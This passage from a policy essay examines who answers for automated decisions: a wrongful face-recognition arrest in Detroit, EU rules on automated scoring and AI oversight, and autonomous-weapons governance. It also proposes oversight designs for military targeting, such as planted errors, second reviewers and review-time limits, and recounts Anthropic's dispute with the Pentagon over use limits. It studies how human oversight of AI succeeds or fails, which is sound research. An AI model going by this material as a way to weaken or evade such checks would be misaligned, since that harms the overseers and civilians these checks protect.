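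The line-up mostly repeated the software's match, though it looked like separate evidence. Software that searches for similar faces will find innocent people who resemble the suspect, and the same resemblance is likely to mislead a witness working from the same blurred image. The detective could have checked where Williams was during the theft. The detective's supervisors and the magistrate who signed the warrant could have asked what connected Williams to the shop besides his face.

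Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks. Detroit's police chief blamed sloppy investigation rather than the software. He was largely right, though the software had brought Williams into the case. Williams sued the city, the chief and the detective. In June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 plus his lawyers' fees, so no court ruled on whether the detective was personally liable. No officer faced criminal charges.

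The settlement also changed what Detroit's police may do:

- They may not arrest anyone on the basis of a face-recognition match alone, or of a match followed directly by a line-up.
- Before putting a matched person in a line-up, they need independent evidence connecting that person to the crime.
- They must train officers in the technology's errors, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
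- They must review cases since 2017 in which they used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce these terms for four years. The rule on line-ups is especially useful for accountability because a supervisor can show from the case file that an officer broke it by going straight from a match to a line-up, without having to prove what the officer believed.

### When does a score count as the decision?

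European Union law has two main rules on who must take responsibility for an automated decision. The older is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

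An organisation could, it seems, get around the word "solely" by having software produce a score and an employee sign the decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. But the bank could not have explained how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so if only the bank's refusal counted, nobody would have to answer for the calculation, which mattered most.

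The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The test therefore depends on how people use the score in practice, even if a person signs the final decision. The court did not say how strong the reliance has to be. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly relies on it enough, but one that overrules the score in a third of cases might not.

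### Two people for a face match

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits and many of those that police use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, stop it and stay alert to automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

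The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, and Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those people. However, EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can most easily lead to detention.

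These duties are not yet binding. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in its "digital omnibus" of amendments, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing.

### Would these rules have named anyone?

| Case | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Would probably have applied where a debt followed automatically from the average | Would probably not have applied, because people wrote all the software's rules |
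| Dutch benefits | Applied from May 2018, if officials relied strongly enough on the scores | Would have required trained overseers within the tax authority |
| Robert Williams | Would not have applied, because a separate EU directive covers police work | Would have required two named people to confirm the match, unless national law made an exception |

Robodebt and the Williams arrest happened outside the EU, so neither rule covered them. Article 22 applied to the Dutch model only from May 2018, about five years after the tax authority began using it. The SCHUFA judgment and the AI Act came after the authority had stopped using it.

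Article 22 places its duties on the organisation that controls the data. It would have given Robodebt's victims a strong claim against Human Services, which could not have relied on the exception for decisions authorised by law, because no law authorised averaging. But the victims already had a good claim against the department. They lacked an official or minister who would answer personally. The SCHUFA reasoning might have helped Dutch parents more, since the tax authority could not have avoided the rule merely by pointing to an official who reviewed each high score. It would still have made the authority answerable, rather than any individual.

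Article 14 comes closer to identifying who is responsible. Under it, the Dutch case would have had designated overseers with authority to disregard the scores, and a manager who gave them no reasons for the scores would have been visibly at fault. The all-or-nothing repayments would still have continued, because they came from the officials' reading of the law, not from the model.

The Williams case fits the two-person check best. Under that check, the log would have contained the names of two people who confirmed that Williams was the man in the video, and perhaps one of them would have objected to a candidate ranked ninth. But the examiner had already said that the match was no basis for an arrest, and the detective treated it as one anyway. If investigators stopped at the log, they could blame two technicians for the detective's decision. Detroit's rules would have been more useful, because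 they apply to the detective.

For a system as simple as Robodebt, publishing the rules might have worked better than oversight. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies explain their automated decisions in plain language and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. A welfare lawyer who saw that the software divided annual income by 26 could have objected before the first letter went out. Published code would not have shown who removed averaging from the Cabinet proposal, because officials made that decision in emails and meetings.

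## Which arrangements keep a responsible human identifiable?

An arrangement should name a person before anything goes wrong, give that person enough knowledge, time and power to prevent it, record what they did, and attach a consequence if they did it badly. Naming somebody, as the EU's two-person check for face matches would, meets only the first of these four requirements. An approver who is named in the log and could be court-martialed, but has only two minutes to check, is a moral crumple zone, meaning a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little chance to prevent.

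### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned it into two conditions they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts relevant to those reasons. The army in the invented strike had a reason to destroy drone parts and a much stronger reason not to bomb families. Its ranking responded only to the first reason, because it did not change when the families moved in.

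Tracing requires investigators to be able to follow the system's actions back to at least one person who both understood what it could do and accepted that others might rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The engineers knew about the rule that old records counted as much as new ones, but thought the customer was responsible for the results. The commander accepted responsibility for the attacks but did not know about the rule. Nobody met both conditions, even though the log listed many people.

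Neither condition requires a human to approve every act. An officer who understands an air-defence system well and switches it on over an empty stretch of sea might satisfy both, while someone who approves eighty targets in a row might still fail both. This seems right to defenders of meaningful control, and it makes the standard harder to fake than a rule that somebody must press a button.

The usual objection to requiring "meaningful human control" is that nobody could enforce it, because it is unclear how much a person must understand and whose reasons count. Crootof wrote in 2016 that the phrase had broad support but no consensus about what it required. Defenders can answer that courts enforce vague standards such as "reasonable care", but courts gave that phrase its meaning through thousands of published cases, and armies publish very few of theirs. A military lawyer today would struggle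 to prove that two minutes was too short for meaningful control, but could easily prove that an officer broke a written minimum of twenty minutes. The standard is therefore more useful for designing such rules than for judging people.

### What the Pentagon requires of itself

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It uses this wording instead of "meaningful human control". The directive, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

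The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons makes some responsible officials identifiable early. Three senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development and again before the military fields them, though some defensive systems are exempt and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need. Operators must have training and an interface they can understand. However, the directive adds little to the ordinary chain of command when it comes to identifying who is responsible for an individual attack, and it contains no penalty of its own.

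The 2023 version of the directive was still the Pentagon's policy in early 2026, when the AI company OpenAI agreed terms for military use of its models and cited it. The terms reportedly bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. What this rules out depends heavily on the directive, which requires "appropriate" judgement and leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate. A defence secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, although Congress has required notice of any change.

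The directive covers weapon systems, including those that suggest targets to an operator. Separate planning software such as Maven seems to fall largely outside it, so the senior review would probably not have examined the kind of system that ranked the warehouse.

### What the UN talks kept and dropped

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its expert group wrote a draft over three years. The accountability section of the December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), started from the principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines at any stage of a weapon's life. Under the draft, states "must" ensure individual accountability through a responsible chain of human command and have effective internal means to investigate incidents. They "should" provide understandable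 interfaces, instructions and training.

That draft was a fair start by the four tests. A chain of command shows investigators where to look, and training gives operators some of the knowledge they need. But the draft required only internal investigations, and the American inquiry into Minab has also been internal. Its accountability section also didn't require a record of what a weapon had done.

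Later drafts partly filled that gap by requiring weapons to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In August 2026 the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed this among the provisions that governments had to keep, but they did not keep it. The South Korean magazine 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21) compared the June draft with the final report in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) and found that all four words had gone. Russia, India and Israel had objected that terms such as "traceability" were unclear. The next day, a delegate from the University of Nottingham defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions. That definition is clear enough to write into a purchasing contract, so vagueness was a weak reason to delete the traceability requirement, whether or not it was a good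 reason to delete "explainability".

The group also removed a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and a cap on how many attacks a weapon may make by itself. Israel's delegation argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to use the available information to estimate harm, and that surprises are common in battle. The United States called the ban redundant because another provision already required lawful use. Austria replied that the ban only restated existing law and that nobody had objected to it before.

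Delegates argued most over word order. The June draft required "human judgement and control", and the final text requires "control and human judgement". According to 한겨레21, Portugal and Pakistan objected that the new order doesn't require the control to be human. Pakistan had earlier explained that both matter because judgement means working out whether a target is lawful and whether the harm would be excessive, while control means being able to act on the answer, for instance by stopping the attack. An approver who sees washing lines at the target but can't reject it has judgement without control. If the approver can reject any target but sees only its rank, they have control without judgement.

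Several governments want the wording to commit them to very little. Türkiye said the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant human control, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia told a meeting in September that states should choose their own forms of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria complained of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had made at the last minute, and warned that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing.

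Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules. The review conference in November instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, the Associated Press reports, with no commitment that it will be binding. The result still has some value, because the responsibility and accountability measures survived in some form and governments now share a description of the weapons, but it will place no new duty on commanders for at least two years.

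A treaty based on this text would probably not cover the decision support used in the warehouse strike, because the text describes weapons that can attack without an operator's intervention, and the approver had to intervene. Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk! that the boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons is less firm than it looks, because the description depends on what a combination of components can do. A ranking system connected to a missile that could fire without approval might count as part of an autonomous weapon, even if the army always had a person approve each strike.

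The ICRC proposed restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, but the governments left this out. A bus that soldiers used last week may be carrying commuters today, and a warehouse's use can change in the same way. The rule would have barred an autonomous weapon from attacking the warehouse, though an approver could still have authorized an attack on it.

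### Green's objection to human oversight

Most safeguards for decision support rely on a person to check the output. The policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require such checks in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), and found that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies expect. He also found that because the policies look reassuring, governments can adopt poor systems and then blame the staff who failed to correct them.

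Green would require an agency, before it adopts a system, to show that using an algorithm for the decision is appropriate and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and approve or reject it. Armies could not publish everything such a review would need, but a parliamentary committee with security clearance could see it.

The experiments on approvers support much of Green's first point, but they do not show that oversight always fails. West Point cadets rejected most of the bad advice they could check for themselves. An army that wants to rely on approvers should therefore have to show that its own approvers catch errors with the screens and time limits they will actually have. Six designs might help, but each passes only some of the tests.

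| Design | Names a person in advance | Gives knowledge, time or power | Leaves a record | Attaches a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Yes | Only if authority comes with the post | Of who held the post | If the rules provide one |
| Signed reasons | No | No | Yes | Makes one easier to impose |
| Limit on recommendations | No | Time | Of the workload | No |
| Option to refuse | No | Power | If the system logs refusals | No |
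| Second reviewer | Adds a person | Knowledge, if they see other evidence | A second answer | No |
| Planted errors | No | Shows whether the approver has enough | Yes | If somebody acts on the results |

### Owners and reasons

A named owner is a person who answers for a system or a decision because they earlier accepted a post that carries that responsibility. British banking offers a precedent, as regulators have required banks since 2016 to write down what each senior manager is responsible for. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the supplier. He had not adequately checked the supplier's assurance that it was ready.

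A named owner could have found out for Centcom whether Maven or its users were checking for stale records. The fine shows that an owner can be answerable for a supplier's work even if they wrote none of the code. But one fine does not show that naming owners makes organisations more careful, and regulators have punished few individuals in this way.

Targeting needs one person responsible for the system and another for each decision. The system's owner would answer for the age of the records, the testing and the time limit, and the commander would answer for each attack. This arrangement takes up an experienced officer's time, and good officers may avoid a post that could end their career. It becomes a formality when the ministry makes a captain with no budget the system's owner, or rotates the post every few months so that each owner can say they inherited the fault. The owner therefore needs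 the power to suspend the system, and should give their successor a signed list of its known faults.

Signed reasons would make each decision traceable to someone, and there is some evidence that they also improve decisions. In *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students performed a simulated flight task with automated help. Those who expected to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer errors from trusting the automation. What people expect to answer for seems important, because an approver who has to explain only why the list is late has no comparable reason to check it.

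Spending one minute writing reasons for each target would add 80 minutes to the review of a list of eighty. The bigger risk is that approvers paste the same sentence each time or sign reasons that the software drafted. A rule could require the approver to name one piece of evidence that did not come from the ranking or its database, and to give its date. To do that truthfully for the warehouse, the approver would have had to look for a newer picture. Requiring reasons only for approvals would also prevent refusal from becoming the harder choice.

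### Time to check and room to refuse

Some medical rules already limit how much one person may review. In the 1980s reporters exposed American laboratories whose overworked staff had missed cancers in cervical smears. Under federal rules that followed, a technician may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours. Laboratories must also re-examine at least a tenth of the cases found negative, and technicians must pass tests on slides with a known diagnosis. This work is comparable to reviewing targets in that a mistake can kill someone.

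At twenty minutes per target, an approver could review 24 in an eight-hour shift, and a list of eighty would need four approvers. At two minutes, one approver could finish the list in under three hours. A commander could evade the limit by counting a street of buildings as one recommendation, and a maximum can turn into a quota. Approvers also need access to images and other intelligence, or the extra time is wasted.

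Approvers also need to be able to refuse. Faas's participants rarely rejected every option, and Milgram's volunteers obeyed more when refusing meant a confrontation. A refusal should take effect at once, without the commander's agreement, and an approver who only has doubts should be able to give an answer such as "not enough evidence". Refusals should not count against anyone's output.

The easiest way to defeat this is to send a refused target to somebody else. Suppose that each of the four approvers has an even chance of spotting that the warehouse is occupied. If the system keeps offering it until someone accepts, the chance that all four refuse is one in sixteen, so the missile launches about 94% of the time. Refused targets should come back only with new evidence, and whoever sees them next should see the refusal too. (Should the second approver know who refused? Probably not, if the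 two differ in rank.)

Refusing can also harm people. If the warehouse had held drone parts, a cautious approver might have left them to be used against a town. That is a good reason to judge approvers by how often they are right, but not to push them towards accepting.

### Does a second reviewer help?

Requiring a second signature is a popular safeguard, but it is easy to overrate. If two reviewers each independently catch half the errors, together they catch 75%. If each relaxes because the other is there, however, and catches only 30%, together they catch 51%, about what one attentive reviewer would catch alone.

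*Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) found that in flight crews, two people were no better than one at avoiding errors from trusting automation. Pilots on the same flight deck share their instruments and much of their training, so they may tend to miss the same things. This fault was worse in Robert Williams's arrest, because the witness who confirmed the software's match relied on the same blurred video as the software.

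The second reviewer should therefore see different evidence and answer a different question. The approver might check whether the intelligence supports an attack. The reviewer would see only a location and a new image, not the rank or the approver's answer. From these, the reviewer would say what people seem to be using the building for. If the reviewer's answer is wrong, investigators will know who gave it.

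Splitting the questions between the reviewer and the commander reduces the risk that each leaves the work to the other. Responsibility is still diffused in Naumov and Tao's formal sense. An army could avoid that by making the reviewer an adviser and having the commander decide last, but then a commander in a hurry could overrule the only person who looked at the roof. For buildings that might be homes, it seems better to keep the reviewer's veto and accept that two people are responsible.

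### Planted errors

An agency can test whether its approvers are checking by inserting recommendations it knows to be wrong. Airport security does something similar, using software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. One reason to do this is that people often overlook things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. An approver using an accurate system has the same problem, and planted errors make real errors seem less rare.

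Planted errors also let the army estimate how often an approver catches mistakes. If an approver sees five planted errors a shift for twenty shifts and catches half, the army can put the true catch rate at roughly 40% to 60%. With only one a shift, the range would be about 28% to 72%, which is too wide to tell a careful approver from a careless one.

Test results can also have consequences for senior people. In 2015 undercover testers got mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, and the government removed the acting head of the screeners' agency from that post. It would have made little sense to blame a 96% failure rate on the screeners alone.

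In targeting, a planted error that somebody accepts must never reach a weapon, so the software has to cancel it and at least one person has to keep the true list of targets. An approver who knows that some targets are fake may also accept a doubtful one more easily, assuming it is probably a test. Auditors can make the exercise worthless by planting only obvious mistakes or by keeping the results inside the unit. Still, only this design would directly produce the evidence Green asks for, and the ministry could use it to see when the other five had become formalities.

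### Can the supplier act as a check?

A company that sells AI to an army can also refuse some uses of it, as the American company Anthropic tried to do with its Claude models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on the 26th.

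The government's response went far beyond ending a contract. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The court called the record behind these measures "slim".

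The Pentagon holds that the law should limit what the military does with software it buys, and that contractors should not add their own limits. One democratic argument for this is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. In court, the company said the government was punishing it for disagreeing. Its lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply not buy a model that didn't suit it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

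Court rulings have been mixed. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to pause the Pentagon's supply-chain risk label on Anthropic, though it thought the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". A California judge's order continued to block the broader government ban (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). On 25 September the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. Anthropic was weighing its options after the ruling (Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026)).

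A supplier's refusal does poorly on the four tests, whoever has the better legal case. It identifies a company rather than a person. The company knows its model but usually not the mission, and its main power is to withdraw the product from everyone, which is useless for stopping one bad strike. The contract leaves a clear record of what the company refused, but the heaviest consequence so far has fallen on the supplier, which may discourage its competitors from refusing. A refusal also protects nobody if a rival accepts the work on looser terms.

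Anthropic's prohibitions would not obviously have prevented the warehouse strike either, because a human approved it. Suppliers could probably do more by showing the age of every record, keeping logs that the customer cannot edit, and stating in the contract what the software does not check. Palantir reportedly added checks for inconsistent intelligence after Minab. An army can require such features in its purchase contract so that it does not have to rely on the supplier to add them voluntarily.

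### The warehouse strike, redesigned

Suppose the ministry had adopted the designs whose benefits seem to outweigh their drawbacks. The minister still wants twice as many targets, but has to sign an order that also sets the highest acceptable share of wrong targets and provides staff to check each one. A colonel owns the system and has the authority to switch it off. The engineers have to tell the colonel how the model treats old records, and the colonel requires an image from the past month for any building the system recommends.

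On the morning of the strike, the warehouse's entry is two years old and has no recent image, so the warehouse is not on the target list. An analyst asks for a new image. If it shows washing lines and the analyst notices them, the warehouse is not struck and the nineteen people living there survive.

If the analyst misses the washing lines, the approver has twenty minutes to examine the same picture and can answer "not enough evidence" without speaking to the commander. If the approver misses them too, a reviewer who has seen neither the rank nor the approver's answer says what the building seems to be for. The commander decides last, sees the date of the image and every earlier refusal, and cannot overrule a refusal without new evidence.

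As an invented example, suppose that one entry in ten is wrong, the recent image exposes 80% of the errors, the approver catches half of the rest, and the reviewer catches half of what remains. About one attack in 180 would then hit the wrong building, compared with about one in 19 with a single approver who caught half the errors. At twelve attacks a day, that is one wrong building about every fifteen days instead of about two every three days. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that an error one person misses is no harder for the next person to see.

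Two twenty-minute reviews of each of eighty targets would take about 53 hours of work, compared with less than three before. The ministry could reduce this by using the reviewer only for buildings that might contain civilians, since a tank in a field is unlikely to have been converted to civilian use. It would probably still have to attack fewer targets or hire more people, and the minister might miss the goal. If the ministry changed neither its staffing nor the number of targets, it would almost certainly be leaving out the checks.

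The rules need an exception for emergencies. If a launcher is about to fire, the commander can skip the reviewer and sign a statement explaining why there was no time. Busy units will be tempted to call everything urgent, so the colonel should count these exceptions and have to explain any increase. Planted errors test the approvers throughout, and if approvers start missing most of them, the colonel must add staff or suspend the system.

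Nineteen people could still die under these arrangements, but the inquiry would be shorter. If someone had switched off the rule about recent images, the colonel would have to explain it. If the picture plainly showed washing lines, the approver and the reviewer would each have a signed answer to defend. If the commander had called a stationary warehouse urgent, the commander would have signed that statement. If the minister had refused the extra staff, the refusal would be in writing. A disciplinary panel could punish any of these breaches without proving that anyone meant to kill civilians. The state could pay the families without waiting for the panel, as Crootof proposes.

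The ministry that ordered the strike would hold all these records and could keep them secret, as the Pentagon has done with its report on Minab. The families would then learn nothing, however good the records were. The log should therefore go automatically to an inspector outside the ministry who can read the classified parts and has the legal power to publish a finding without the minister's consent.
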